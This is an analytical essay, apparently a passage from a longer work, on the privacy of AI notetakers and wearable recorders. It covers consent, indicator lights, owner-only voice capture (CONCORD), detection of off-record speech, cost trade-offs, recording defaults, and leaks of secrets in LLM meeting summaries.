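Granola, like some other notetakers, records through the user's own device without a bot and sends no message to the other participants, according to The Next Web's *People are quietly recording every conversation they have with AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The user starts the recording and has full control of it. Because no bot joins the meeting, checking the participant list, as the Ontario hospital now requires its staff to do, does not reveal the recording.

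When people can't see a recorder, the user can still tell them about it. Telling them aloud is probably better notice than an icon in a list of forty names, but it depends entirely on the user. Heidi Liou of Limitless, a start-up that sold both a meeting app and a wearable microphone, warned users in the help page *The importance of consent* that other people in a meeting would not know about the recording unless the user told them.

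The habit has also spread beyond work. Emmie Chang, who founded the start-up Yuzu Labs, records first dates and sends the transcripts to the chatbot Claude for feedback. Other users described recording therapy sessions, doctor's visits and dinners with friends without telling the other people. Sending a transcript of a date to an AI company changes the recipient and the transmission principle, and the other person has no chance to object.

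### Indicator lights

A light on a wearable device can alert people to recording even if the wearer doesn't tell them, provided that they see it and know what it means. Giving people notice is becoming more important as smart glasses spread. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures in which shipments of glasses without displays more than doubled in each half of 2025 compared with a year earlier.

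Research on recording status lights is mostly discouraging. According to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), Koelle and colleagues found that the lights are often too subtle to tell bystanders about recording, and Bhardwaj and colleagues reported that the sleek design of modern glasses tends to hide the camera.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 people who answered as bystanders, all in mainland China. Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered the glasses' lights sufficient. Around four in ten in each group said the lights were too small, and similar numbers said they meant nothing to people unfamiliar with the product. Many also pointed out that bright surroundings wash the lights out and that a wearer can cover them. The researchers had explained the lights beforehand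 with annotated photographs, so respondents were judging a signal they understood. Unexplained lights seen across a room would presumably work less well, but the survey did not test how many people would notice them.

Sound alerts were the most popular addition in the survey, with support from 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers. But when Wang and colleagues then interviewed ten design researchers and ten users of camera glasses about twelve protective technologies, sound alerts got mediocre ratings. One user complained that it was awkward to have "suddenly a loud voice during photography". Another doubted that being notified was worth much by itself, asking, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

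The survey also compared what bystanders expect with what wearers would offer in six scenes, including a street, a hospital, a gym and a meeting room. Wearers rated recording as reasonable in all six, even the gym, where their average was just above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Bystanders were more worried, averaging 5.07 for privacy concern against 4.59 for wearers. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the groups a "persistent chasm", which seems too strong because the groups differed significantly overall on only two of the ten kinds of information and protection in the survey. These were control over sharing, where the gap reached about one point in the gym, and consent before recording, where it reached 0.8 points. The disagreement is narrow, but it concerns the two protections that would give bystanders the most say.

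In the meeting room, 35% of bystanders said they would passively accept the recording, compared with 10–15% in the other scenes. The researchers suspect that workplace dynamics, which also weaken consent, discourage people from resisting.

These results may not fully apply to microphones. The sample was highly educated, the scenes were hypothetical and the devices were cameras. Across the scenes, 52% to 80% of bystanders planned to avoid the camera, which was the most common plan. Bystanders can turn away from a camera, but they would have to stop talking to avoid a microphone in the same room.

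The interviewees gave their highest privacy ratings to geofencing, which disables recording automatically in places such as changing rooms. It takes the burden off bystanders, though GPS can't distinguish between floors of a building. It would also have done little for Ana, who mentioned her leave in the same meeting, and presumably the same room, as the project discussion. Geofencing protects people where the location determines what is appropriate, which isn't the case in most offices.

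### Asking the user at the moment of use

Phones ask for permission before an app uses the camera or the user's location. A 2022 study by Malkin and colleagues tested whether an assistant that listens all the time could also ask for permission. They recruited 23 pairs of people who already knew each other, mostly couples and relatives, and had them plan a dinner, a weekend and a holiday over a video call. As each pair talked, a researcher playing the assistant ran searches by hand and offered weather forecasts, recipes and ticket prices on a shared screen, with a delay of 5 to 25 seconds.

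The assistant asked the pair for permission before an app could send any of their conversation over the internet. For example, it asked whether the weather app could share the word "Hawaii". Each pair tried three designs. The first asked every time. The second let people set rules, such as always allowing the calendar app to have dates. The third asked once or twice per app and then behaved as though it had learned their preferences.

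The requests did help people catch misuse. In each session, an app unrelated to the topic, such as one for celebrity gossip or bedtime stories, requested the last thing anyone had said. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests, but most participants thought the requests were a bug, like Siri mishearing, and few suspected an attempt to take their data.

Everyone found it annoying to answer every time. Nearly half found the rules confusing. Some, for example, couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to the words they had just said. A slight majority preferred the learning design to the rules, but a sizeable minority didn't want an algorithm to decide for them. People refused legitimate apps mostly because the help wasn't useful at that moment, so software that learned from those refusals could wrongly treat a lack of interest as a wish for privacy.

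Many participants liked a fourth option, which the researchers only described to them. With this option, the assistant would approve everything automatically and let the user review it later. This is probably the weakest protection of the four, because people rarely review what was approved. Two of the designs in the sessions had a review screen, and only a minority of participants opened it, mostly out of curiosity.

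All of these designs also act only after the assistant has heard the conversation. Malkin and colleagues assumed that the company behind the assistant could be trusted with all the audio, so the permissions controlled only what its apps could pass on. Participants seemed to sense this limit. When asked about reading a credit card number aloud near the device, only one would have relied on the permissions alone. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device. Both members of each pair had also agreed to take part in the study, whereas a dinner guest who sees "Allow" and "Deny" on the host's screen may not feel entitled to answer.

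The study recommends keeping continuous listening off by default and having users turn it on for a particular conversation or a short period. During that time, the assistant could approve requests automatically, but it would block financial information and other known sensitive topics, and ask before it bought or sent anything. The evidence for this default is mixed, since the paper says at one point that constant listening did not bother people on the whole, and at another that it made most of them uncomfortable. The case is stronger for bystanders, because deliberately starting a session gives the user a natural moment to tell everyone else, which an always-on device never provides.

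### Asking the person whose voice it is

A product could refuse to keep a stranger's voice until the stranger agreed. According to press reports in 2024, Limitless offered this as a "consent mode" for its Pendant, a wearable microphone that can record all day, but the mode was off by default. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, called that default "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in the university's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*.

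It is unclear whether the mode ever reached customers, and the company's help pages on consent don't mention it. An early page by Liou, *How do you get consent to record with the Pendant?*, pointed to the light, which wearers could dim but not turn off. A later one, *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording*, says the light is not enough. It requires wearers to ask before they record, to stop if anyone refuses, and to delete what they captured of anyone who did not agree. It also tells them not to leave the Pendant on all the time, although the company's *Pendant FAQ* advertised that they could.

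The duty to ask therefore fell to the wearer, and the device did not enforce it. *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, the page for non-wearers, advised people to ask the wearer to switch the device off. It also said that the app might help the wearer recognise speakers across recordings.

Meta then bought the company. Siroker (2025), in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, announced that sales of the Pendant had ended on 5 December 2025. The company would support existing customers through 2026, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and five other countries, where the service closed.

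A consent mode would have had to collect some data even about people who refused consent. To detect a new voice, the software must analyse it and compare it with stored voices. To respect a refusal the following week, it must also keep something that identifies the person who refused. Collecting this data may be acceptable if it avoids a full transcript.

A working version exists for meetings. Webex's *Require explicit consent before meeting attendees are recorded* describes a pop-up that asks each participant to agree when someone starts a recording, a saved transcript or the AI assistant. It too is off by default. Anyone who declines goes into a read-only mode, where they can listen but presumably not contribute, which keeps their voice out of the record. They couldn't present in that mode, so anyone who is supposed to present has no real option to refuse.

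### Keeping only the owner's voice

More than half of the pairs in the 2022 permission study asked, unprompted, for a device that would respond only to voices it recognised. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter framework, CONCORD, in which each person's assistant records only its owner.

The first component is a speaker check that runs on the owner's phone. It compares short stretches of sound with the owner's voice and discards those that don't match. It can mistakenly record a bystander (a false positive) or discard something the owner said (a false negative). Srivastava and colleagues considered false positives worse, so they set the threshold to let through about 1% of other people's speech and accepted losing more of the owner's.

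In a test on 2,612 minutes of conversation from YouTube, the check wrongly accepted 0.8%. The software examined a two-second stretch every 1.5 seconds, or 2,400 an hour. With a 0.8% error rate, about 19 stretches from an hour of somebody else's talk would get through, which is enough to capture a name or a diagnosis but not a conversation.

The share of the owner's speech that CONCORD keeps is less certain. The paper reports a true-positive rate of 99.2% and a false-negative rate of about 12%. These should add up to 100%, because the check either keeps or loses each stretch of the owner's speech. The 99.2% is exactly 100% minus the 0.8% false-positive rate, so it is probably the share of other people's speech that the check rejected. In that case, CONCORD keeps about 88% of its owner's speech.

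The result is a one-sided transcript. If Alice suggests a café and Bob replies "okay, see you there at eight", Bob's assistant records the time but not the place. A language model, GPT-4.1, first tries to fill such gaps from Bob's earlier remarks, location, Wi-Fi network and calendar. It then checks for details that are still missing, such as the name, dose or frequency of a medicine, or the building, floor or room for a place, using a list of what is required. Bob's assistant requests any missing details from Alice's assistant, which has recorded her side.

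Alice's assistant must then decide whether to answer. It judges the relationship from the way the two people talk. Titles and formal phrasing suggest a professional relationship, first names a social one, and endearments or unexplained references to "the bedroom" an intimate one. If the signs are ambiguous, it assumes the more distant relationship. It then applies this table:

| Relationship | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
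|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Reveal | Reveal | Reveal |
| Social | Reveal | Ask the owner | Withhold |
| Professional | Ask the owner | Withhold | Withhold |

The assistant can ask the owner with a private buzz and wait for approval. It can also send a partial answer with the sensitive details removed. If Alice spoke guardedly, for example by mentioning "some personal stuff", the assistant treats the information as more sensitive.

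Before consulting the table, the assistant applies a hard lock that stops it from giving the most sensitive data, such as bank credentials and government ID numbers, to anyone who is not an intimate contact. The lock is a fixed rule in code, so the language model can't override it. In the paper's notation, the assistant aborts if σ(E) > L, where σ(E) is the sensitivity of the item E and L is the level of the relationship. This works only if L rises with closeness, but the paper numbers intimate relationships as level 1 and professional ones as level 3. If that numbering is reversed and sensitivity rises from 1 to 3, the formula blocks exactly the three "withhold" cells in the table.

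In tests, CONCORD withheld information in 97% of the cases where it should have, and shared it in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate. The second figure matters because an assistant that never answered would score 100% on the first. A language model that reasoned through each case and then reviewed its own answer scored 94% on withholding but only 12% on sharing. A model without those steps scored 66.5% and 56.3%. CONCORD also found 91.4% of the gaps in the transcripts, about twice as many as either alternative.

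A language model wrote the roughly 5,700 two-person dialogues used in these tests, with instructions to include at least 15 vague references and eight useful queries in about 15 minutes of talk. Real conversations are probably less suited to the assistant. Srivastava and colleagues tested the speaker check separately, on the YouTube audio, so the results don't show how well the later steps work when an eighth of the owner's speech is missing. They leave group conversations, where people talk over each other, to future work. The design also needs both people to have a compatible assistant. The speaker check runs on the phone, but GPT-4.1 normally runs on OpenAI's servers, which would make OpenAI a recipient of the owner's half of the conversation.

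The disclosure table has a different weakness, which better data wouldn't fix. It classifies relationships only by closeness and information only by sensitivity. A doctor and a line manager both count as professional contacts, so if the owner's symptoms and salary are equally sensitive, the assistant must either share both with both people or withhold even the symptoms from the doctor. At the intimate level, it reveals everything, including bank credentials, to anyone who talks to the owner like a partner.

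Recording only the owner also protects other people less than it appears to. Suppose Ben wears such an assistant and Ana tells him about her medical leave. The assistant would discard her words, but if Ben answered, "I'm sorry, Ana, I hope the leave goes well", it would keep that sentence because he said it. Checking who is speaking can't detect that the sentence is about Ana. To keep her leave out of Ben's notes, the assistant would have to judge the content of what he said.

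## Telling off-record speech from on-record speech

To keep Ana's leave out of Ben's notes, an assistant would have to recognise that she was speaking off the record. Journalists and minute-takers have long made this kind of judgement, and their rules include options other than recording a remark or ignoring it.

### What "off the record" allows

The Office of the US Trade Representative and the State Department give reporters almost the same ground rules for interviewing officials. The reporter and the official must agree before the conversation how the reporter may use it. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has a rule for meetings that lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there.

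| Condition | May the listener pass on the content? | May the listener name the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes, word for word | Yes |
| On background | Yes | Only by an agreed description, such as "Administration official" |
| On deep background | Yes, as something "it is understood that" | No |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No |
| Off the record | No | No |

Each of these conditions is a transmission principle. An official could tell the same reporter the same fact under any of them, and the condition alone would determine what the reporter may do with the fact.

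USTR describes off-the-record information as "meant only for the education of the reporter", and the news agency AP rules out only publishing it. Under either definition, the reporter can still remember what was said. A director who says "not for the minutes" usually also wants no lasting record to exist.

An assistant could therefore treat a remark as off-record to different degrees. It could keep nothing, keep the remark for one person only, or share it without the speaker's name. Ana might not mind if Ben's own notes reminded him to cover her work in March, but she would mind a line about it in the shared summary.

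Removing the name is the least reliable of these protections, because the rest of the text may identify the speaker. The Moscow Times' *Oops McFaul outed in government transcript of off the record call* describes a State Department transcript of a background call. The department had replaced the speakers' names with labels such as "Senior State Department Official One" and cut the places where people named each other, but readers could still tell that one of them was the diplomat Michael McFaul. Hiding a name is even harder in a small team. If the summary said that "a team member" had requested medical leave, Ana's manager would know it was one of four people.

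### How minute-takers choose

ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), guidance from a British professional body for company secretaries, says that minutes should record "what was done, not what was said", with enough context to show that the board decided properly. For each item, they should include the decision, the reasons for it, the main arguments and challenges, and any action with its owner and deadline. They should omit suggestions to a presenter unless these matter at board level. If the outcome is unclear, the minute-taker should interrupt and ask.

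*Point of Order*, a memo from the city attorney of Madison, Wisconsin, is stricter. It follows *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used American manual for meetings, in leaving almost all discussion out of the minutes. The attorney reasons that anyone but a stenographer has to choose what to record, and people will then disagree about what was said. ICSA also opposes verbatim records, but on the grounds that they discourage candid discussion and bury the key points.

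Under both approaches, the minute-taker starts with an empty page and adds what matters. Ana's leave would stay out because it isn't a decision about the project, and nobody would have to decide whether she had spoken in confidence. An AI notetaker that starts from a full transcript has to work out what to remove, which is harder because off-record remarks can be about anything, while decisions and tasks are fairly easy to describe.

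Minutes also leave out most names, whereas an AI transcript puts a name beside every line. By convention the board takes collective responsibility, so ICSA would normally name only certain people, such as those who present a paper, take on a task, declare a conflict of interest or ask for their dissent to be noted. One respondent to ICSA's consultation warned that naming people "can and does affect what directors will say".

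### Signals in the conversation

The clearest signal that a remark is off the record is an explicit statement such as "not for the minutes". ICSA notes that people say this after a remark as well as before it. It accepts that people make such remarks in meetings, although purists think they shouldn't. A minute-taker can cross out a sentence when the request comes late, but an assistant that shows a live transcript has already displayed it to everyone with access. To honour a late request, the assistant would have to delay the text or be able to delete every copy.

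Journalists are less willing to accept late requests to go off the record. According to PR News' *What is off the record*, most of them treat a conversation as on the record unless someone sets other terms in advance. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance for broadcast newsrooms, advises stations to have a policy for people who ask for anonymity after an interview. The strict rule makes sense for officials who might want to withdraw an embarrassing admission, but less so for colleagues in a meeting, who never agreed to be sources.

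Explicit statements can also be ambiguous. AP warns that people understand the terms differently, and Oxford University Press' *Levels of attribution* says that some people ask to be off the record when they mean on background. It may also be unclear whether the phrase covers one sentence or the next ten minutes. Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* reports that some people now object in advance by putting "I do not consent to transcribing or recording" in their Zoom display names. Software could easily read that notice, but it applies to the whole meeting and doesn't identify which remarks are sensitive. The most common failure is probably that people don't say anything about confidentiality, as when Ana didn't say that her leave was confidential because, among friends, she had no reason to.

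Arrivals and departures are easy to detect on a video call because the participant list gives the exact times. A notetaker that checked the list could have avoided sending Bilzerian the investors' later conversation. In a meeting room, someone who has left sounds the same as someone who has stopped talking. A departure affects who should receive the next passage more than whether that passage belongs in the record. For example, when a director with a conflict of interest leaves the room, ICSA wants the minutes to record the departure, and the discussion that follows is still fully on-record.

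Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) suggests separate invitations or time-limited access for people who attend only one agenda item. This protects the rest of the discussion without anyone having to judge its content. In the project meeting, it would have hidden Ana's leave from Dev, but it would also have hidden the new deadline.

Talk before a meeting starts and after it ends is more likely to be off-record. Monge IT Consulting suggests that hosts start recording once the chatter has died down and stop after the last item, but notes that this loses any useful talk outside those times. Some of that talk may be important. ICSA cites 2010 seminars with the UK's financial regulator, where firms said that directors often challenge proposals outside formal board discussions. With a wristband worn all day, there is no agenda to show when on-record talk starts and ends.

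A change of addressee, volume or register can suggest an aside, as when someone turns to a neighbour and speaks more quietly. On a video call, people can't turn to a neighbour, and headsets even out differences in volume. In a room, a quiet speaker may be shy or far from the microphone, so a notetaker that dropped quiet speech would leave out some of the people who already find it hardest to be heard. Register is also unreliable in an informal team, where people make decisions by saying things like "yeah, let's do Friday".

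An assistant can't reliably identify off-record speech by checking for sensitive topics. That check would probably have caught Ana's remark, since "medical leave" is an obvious phrase to look for, but sensitive speech is often on-record. ICSA says that minutes should normally name people whose appointment or resignation the board discusses, and a disciplinary hearing needs a careful record because so much depends on it. Off-record speech can also sound routine. A team's complaint that the manager keeps moving deadlines has the same vocabulary as a decision to move one.

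The last signal is hedging or avoidance. CONCORD, the owner-only assistant, treats phrases such as "some personal stuff" as a reason for caution. But people also hedge when they are unsure or being polite. "I'm not certain we can finish by March" may be the most useful sentence in a project meeting, and a filter for hedging could remove it. The signal also tends to be missing when people trust each other. Ana told Ben and Chloe plainly that she had requested medical leave, but she might have been vague with people she knew less well.

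Several signals together are stronger evidence than any one of them. Ana's remark was about her health and came just after someone left, which might be enough for an assistant to hold it back. In the complaints about the manager, there would be almost no signal except the manager's absence.

### What researchers have measured

No published benchmark appears to test whether software can identify off-record speech in real meetings. Researchers have measured performance on two related tasks: detecting whom a speaker is talking to (addressee detection) and detecting whether a speaker is talking to the machine (device-directed speech detection).

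Addressee detection matters because remarks to one colleague are more likely than remarks to the whole group to be asides. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten recorded four-person meetings. For each of 4,051 utterances, models had to decide whether the speaker was addressing a particular person, the group or nobody in particular. Always answering "the group" would have been right 47.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the transcript, audio and video, was right 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than a much simpler model that the researchers had trained for the task.

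They also compared Gemini with people on 347 utterances from two of the meetings. Gemini scored 61.4% and the people scored 66.6%. The human score may be low because all twelve participants were non-native English speakers and could not hear what came after each utterance. But the task is also ambiguous. Even the trained annotators who originally labelled these meetings, and who had the entire conversation, reached an agreement of only about 0.45 to 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

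More sensors don't seem to help much with identifying the addressee. In *BEARING*, Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026) used a microphone array to find the direction of each voice and marked it on the video for an AI model. Across 9,498 utterances, this raised the model's accuracy at identifying the speaker from 54% to 74%. But its accuracy at identifying the addressee rose by only about two points. With the transcript alone, the model identified the addressee about as accurately as with any visual input, at 52% to 62% depending on the recordings. Lobandi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling a remark to one person from a remark to the group, which depends more on the words than on where people are sitting.

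Newer or larger models may do better. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) tested GPT-4o on three-person conversations in Japanese. The model struggled, sometimes answering that a remark had no particular addressee when it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dates from 2025, and Lobandi and colleagues used a fairly small model. But a better model can't remove the ambiguity about whom a remark is addressed to. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) treats being addressed as a matter of degree. This fits Ana's case, because she may have been speaking mainly to Ben while being happy for Chloe to hear.

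Results are better for speech directed at a device. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, built software that decides whether to pass speech on to a voice assistant before anything transcribes it. They tested it on 60 hours of speech with several people present. Using audio alone, it passed on 83% of the speech meant for the device, and 89% of what it passed on was meant for the device. Adding a camera raised these figures to 93% and 97%. The developers ran the tests themselves on their company's private data.

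Detecting speech directed at a device would help an assistant notice a command such as "don't write that down". But people in a meeting rarely talk to the notetaker, so a filter that kept only device-directed speech would discard the new deadline along with Ana's leave. People also tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to machines than to each other, but these acoustic cues are little help in judging whether they would accept a remark in the minutes.

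Earlier conversation improved results in studies of both tasks. Without it, Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 38.3%, and Kim and colleagues' system fell from 0.95 to 0.57 on a score that combines the two kinds of error. Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues at Apple cut false alarms by 20–40% at a fixed rate of missed requests, partly by giving the model the user's previous request (*Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, 2024).

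An assistant therefore can't judge each sentence well as it arrives, so it has to hold some conversation first, including speech it will later discard. It may not need to hold much. In tests by Fukuda and colleagues, one text-only model improved as it was given more of the preceding conversation, up to 40 utterances, which is less than three minutes of talk at the pace of these meetings. The assistant would need to hold speech longer to honor requests to keep a remark off the record that come after the remark.

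There is less evidence on detecting sensitive remarks. Srivastava and colleagues tested CONCORD on deciding whether to answer another assistant's question, not on judging whether the speakers would accept a remark in the record. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people remember conversations, cites benchmarks in which language models reasoned poorly about the norms of a context even when they could recite privacy policies.

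A proper benchmark would be hard to build. In the meetings that Fukuda and colleagues used, volunteers played members of a design team on camera, so they had little reason to say anything they wouldn't want on record. To collect real off-record speech, researchers would have to record what people least want recorded. Researchers could ask teams to mark the private passages after their own meetings, and then release only the accuracy scores, but people who agreed to that might be unusually relaxed about being recorded.

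### The cost of each error

Since no detector will be certain, an assistant needs a rule for doubtful passages. Let p be the probability that a passage is off-record, H the harm of wrongly keeping it and B the loss from wrongly dropping on-record speech. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of pH, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Keeping is better when

pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B/(B + H).

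If the two errors are equally bad, the assistant should keep any passage that is more likely than not to be on-record. If keeping an off-record passage is 20 times as bad as dropping an on-record one, the assistant should keep a passage only when the chance that it is off-record is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore drop a passage that is 90% likely to be on-record, because the chance that it is off-record is 10%. Kim and colleagues also set their threshold by comparing how bad two errors are, but in their case letting the wrong speech through mainly wastes computing.

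Off-record speech is probably rare in most working conversations, so even a good detector can drop more on-record speech than off-record speech. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant hears 600 utterances a day, 2% of them off-record, and its detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Over 20 working days, it mistakenly keeps 12 of the 240 off-record utterances and drops 588 of the 11,760 on-record ones, or about 29 a day. Only 28% of the utterances it drops are off-record.

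The next table compares detectors of different accuracy with no detector. H is still 20 times B, and the total loss is in units of B, so each wrongly dropped utterance counts as 1 and each wrongly kept one as 20.

| Method | On-record utterances dropped per day | Off-record utterances kept in 20 days | Total cost in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 240 | 4,800 |
| Detector, 60% right | 235 | 96 | 6,624 |
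| Detector, 80% right | 118 | 48 | 3,312 |
| Detector, 95% right | 29 | 12 | 828 |
| Keep nothing | 588 | 0 | 11,760 |

With the errors weighted this way, a detector has to be right about 71% of the time on both off-record and on-record speech to do better than keeping everything. Addressee detection is a different task, so its scores of 50–60% don't carry over directly, but they give little reason to assume that an off-record detector would reach 71% today. The 80% detector does better than keeping everything, but it would still drop a fifth of the on-record conversation, which most users would find intolerable.

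The calculation treats all errors of one kind as equally harmful, but they aren't. Most on-record utterances are things like "right" and "can you see my screen?", and the assistant can drop 29 of those without harm, unlike the sentence that sets the deadline. The chair can reduce the risk of losing a decision by following ICSA's advice to sum up the outcome of each item aloud, which gives the assistant a second chance to catch it. The harm from recording off-record speech varies even more, because the remark could be a mildly embarrassing joke or a disclosure that loses someone a promotion.

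Besides keeping or dropping a doubtful passage, the assistant could store it where only the speaker can see it, which lowers H without losing the content. With the 95% detector, the assistant would show people about 41 passages a day in total. Few people would check that many, so any passages they ignore should probably expire rather than go into the summary.

The rule also doesn't specify who chooses H and B. The user bears most of the loss from incomplete notes, while bystanders bear most of the harm from notes that contain too much, so a user who sets the threshold alone has an incentive to underestimate H. A company that sells notetakers has the same incentive, because its customers notice missing notes but may never hear about a colleague's embarrassment.

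### Which default to start from

The default applies when nobody says whether a remark is on-record, which is most of the time. The strictest default is to record only what people declare to be on-record. Formal minutes come close to this, since a board marks its decisions with phrases such as "it was resolved that". The assistant would not record Ana's leave unless she asked it to. The table makes this default look worse than it is, because it counts every lost utterance equally, and a short declaration can preserve most of what matters. But people don't usually declare their remarks on-record in ordinary meetings, so the assistant would miss many small commitments. The chair would also gain a good deal of control over the record by making most of the declarations.

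The opposite default is to record everything except declared exceptions. Journalists do this, and Chatham House normally holds its own events on the record. It works for officials who know the rules and have press officers to remind them, and for boards that assign someone to watch for exceptions. Clifford Chance advises companies to authorise whoever oversees the tool to switch it off when a sensitive legal matter comes up unexpectedly, and suggests a standing agenda item as a reminder. In the illustration above, speakers would have to declare about 83% of their off-record remarks for this default to match the 95% detector. That seems unlikely in a project meeting, where declaring a remark off the record also alerts everyone that something delicate is coming.

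A third approach is to capture everything and filter it before sharing. This gives the assistant the best chance of judging correctly what is off the record, because it can use the whole conversation, including a late "please leave that out". Company secretaries set a respectable precedent by taking much fuller notes than the minutes they write. Comsure (2024) repeats the standard advice to destroy those notes once the board has approved the minutes.

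The weakness is that the full record exists in the meantime. Clifford Chance warns that companies may have to disclose transcripts in litigation or to employees who request their personal data, and that they shouldn't assume deletion happens automatically. The law firm DLA Piper strongly discourages recording board meetings. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of AI systems that listen in on conversations, cites a 2019 study in which fewer than half of respondents would be comfortable with an always-listening device recording them in private spaces.

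An assistant can ask the people present instead of guessing, but their answer depends on how it asks. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an AI agent that joins Zoom meetings as a visible participant and speaks. Its developers assume that people consent if they join after being told about the agent. This is a low standard, since an employee may have to attend anyway. Clifford Chance says that informing participants doesn't in itself establish consent. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items*, a 2023 study of AI meeting recaps, some participants were uncomfortable when researchers asked them to record their meetings, but agreed after the researchers explained how they would protect the data. The explanation may have reassured them, or they may have found it awkward to refuse.

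Agreement at the start of a meeting also can't cover remarks that nobody anticipated. If an agent like Jarvis is unsure whether to include one in the summary, it would be better to ask the person concerned privately before the summary goes out than to ask aloud. A minute-taker can ask aloud about an unclear decision, but asking "Ana, should I include your medical leave?" in front of everyone would be a poor way to protect her privacy.

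None of these defaults suits every setting. In a project meeting, the assistant should probably store the conversation temporarily and then, like a minute-taker, record only decisions, reasons and tasks. It would send doubtful passages only to the person who spoke and delete the rest. This keeps the deadline and most likely leaves out Ana's leave, even without a reliable detector of off-record speech, but it depends on the assistant actually deleting the rest. For a dinner with friends, where few people expect minutes and nobody chairs, the strictest default seems right, and the wearer can ask when something is worth keeping.

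### When the weaker party wants a record

Junior employees are especially at risk of an assistant wrongly keeping their words, because they may not feel able to object to a manager's recorder or to say "off the record" in front of the manager. Any default that relies on people objecting will protect senior people better. An assistant could partly correct for this by letting people withdraw a remark privately, without giving a reason.

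But a record can also protect people with less power. ICSA says that boards normally agree when a director asks for dissent to appear in the minutes, which may help that director if the decision later proves unlawful. An engineer who warned about a deadline has a similar reason to want the warning kept in the notes. If participants could remove anything they had said, a manager could remove a promise or a threat. One respondent to ICSA's consultation said that directors sometimes try to add or remove content in ordinary minutes to make themselves look better, and that the company secretary needs the chair's support to resist.

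DLA Piper advises directors to destroy their personal notes and says the minutes should ideally be the only record, to minimise liability risks. That protects the company, sometimes against people with a fair complaint. Clifford Chance suggests that companies consider switching AI tools off when boards discuss grievances or whistleblowing. This may well protect the employee who complained, since fewer people can learn who it was, but it also means that no transcript will show how the board responded.

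A fairer arrangement would treat personal disclosures differently from the exercise of authority. Ana should be able to remove what she said about her own health. But suppose the manager had been in the meeting and had replied that this was a bad time for someone hoping to be promoted. Ana might want to keep that reply, and the manager might say it was off the record. The two remarks would be seconds apart, on the same subject and among the same people, so a filter based on topic or timing would probably drop both. If each speaker controlled only their own words, the manager could delete the reply Ana needed. A private copy of what others had said to her about her leave would serve her better, even though the manager would then be the one recorded against their wishes.

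## Deciding what goes into a summary and who receives it

After an assistant chooses what to record, someone still has to decide who should read each part, because a remark can belong in the record without being appropriate for every recipient. For example, a pay decision should be in the notes of the two managers who made it but not in an email to the whole department.

### Items and recipients

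*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a grid with a row for each private item and a column for each recipient. Sharing even one item with a recipient for whom it is inappropriate is a leak.

In the project meeting, suppose that Ana's leave is one of three private remarks that people make after Dev has gone. Ben says he has applied for a job in another department, and Chloe says she is behind because she is caring for her father. With five people on the invitation (the four who attended and the manager), there are 15 pairs of item and recipient. If the notetaker handles each pair correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

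1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

An assistant that seems very accurate would therefore leak something after about one in four such meetings. In a team of 20, the same three remarks would make 60 pairs, and the chance of a leak would rise to 70%. To reduce that chance to 1% with five recipients, the assistant would have to judge each pair correctly about 99.93% of the time.

The calculation overstates the risk in two ways. It counts every error as a leak, but Ana, Ben and Chloe heard all three remarks, so sending them a copy does less harm. If only errors involving Dev and the manager count, six pairs remain and the chance of a leak is about 11%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an assistant that misses the sensitivity of Ana's leave for one recipient will probably miss it for all of them. When everyone gets the same email, the assistant makes only three decisions, one per remark, and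 at 98% accuracy the chance of a leak is about 6%. But a leak in a shared email reaches everyone, so the email can include only what every recipient is entitled to know.

### Secrets in meeting summaries

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on this problem with 20 meeting transcripts, which GPT-4 wrote for a benchmark called ConfAIde. In each, three people discuss a secret about an absent colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something that everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague and a fifth person then join, and nobody repeats either piece of information. The model being tested is told to respect privacy and write a summary that will go automatically to all five.

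GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and left out the public information in 10%. ChatGPT did worse, at 57% and 27%. An older OpenAI model revealed the secret only 9% of the time but omitted the public information 64% of the time, so a low leak rate alone doesn't show that a model summarizes well. Results also varied between attempts. When GPT-4 summarized each transcript ten times, it leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the transcripts. Telling it to work step by step barely changed its leak rate, at 40%, and about doubled its omissions, to 21%.

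The 2023 scores are out of date, but the task still isolates the error well. It is easier than Ana's case in one respect, because the speakers say that the matter is secret. The scoring was crude because the researchers searched the summaries for exact words. If a summary paraphrased the secret, it would have been scored as keeping it, and if it paraphrased the deadline, it would have been scored as leaving it out.

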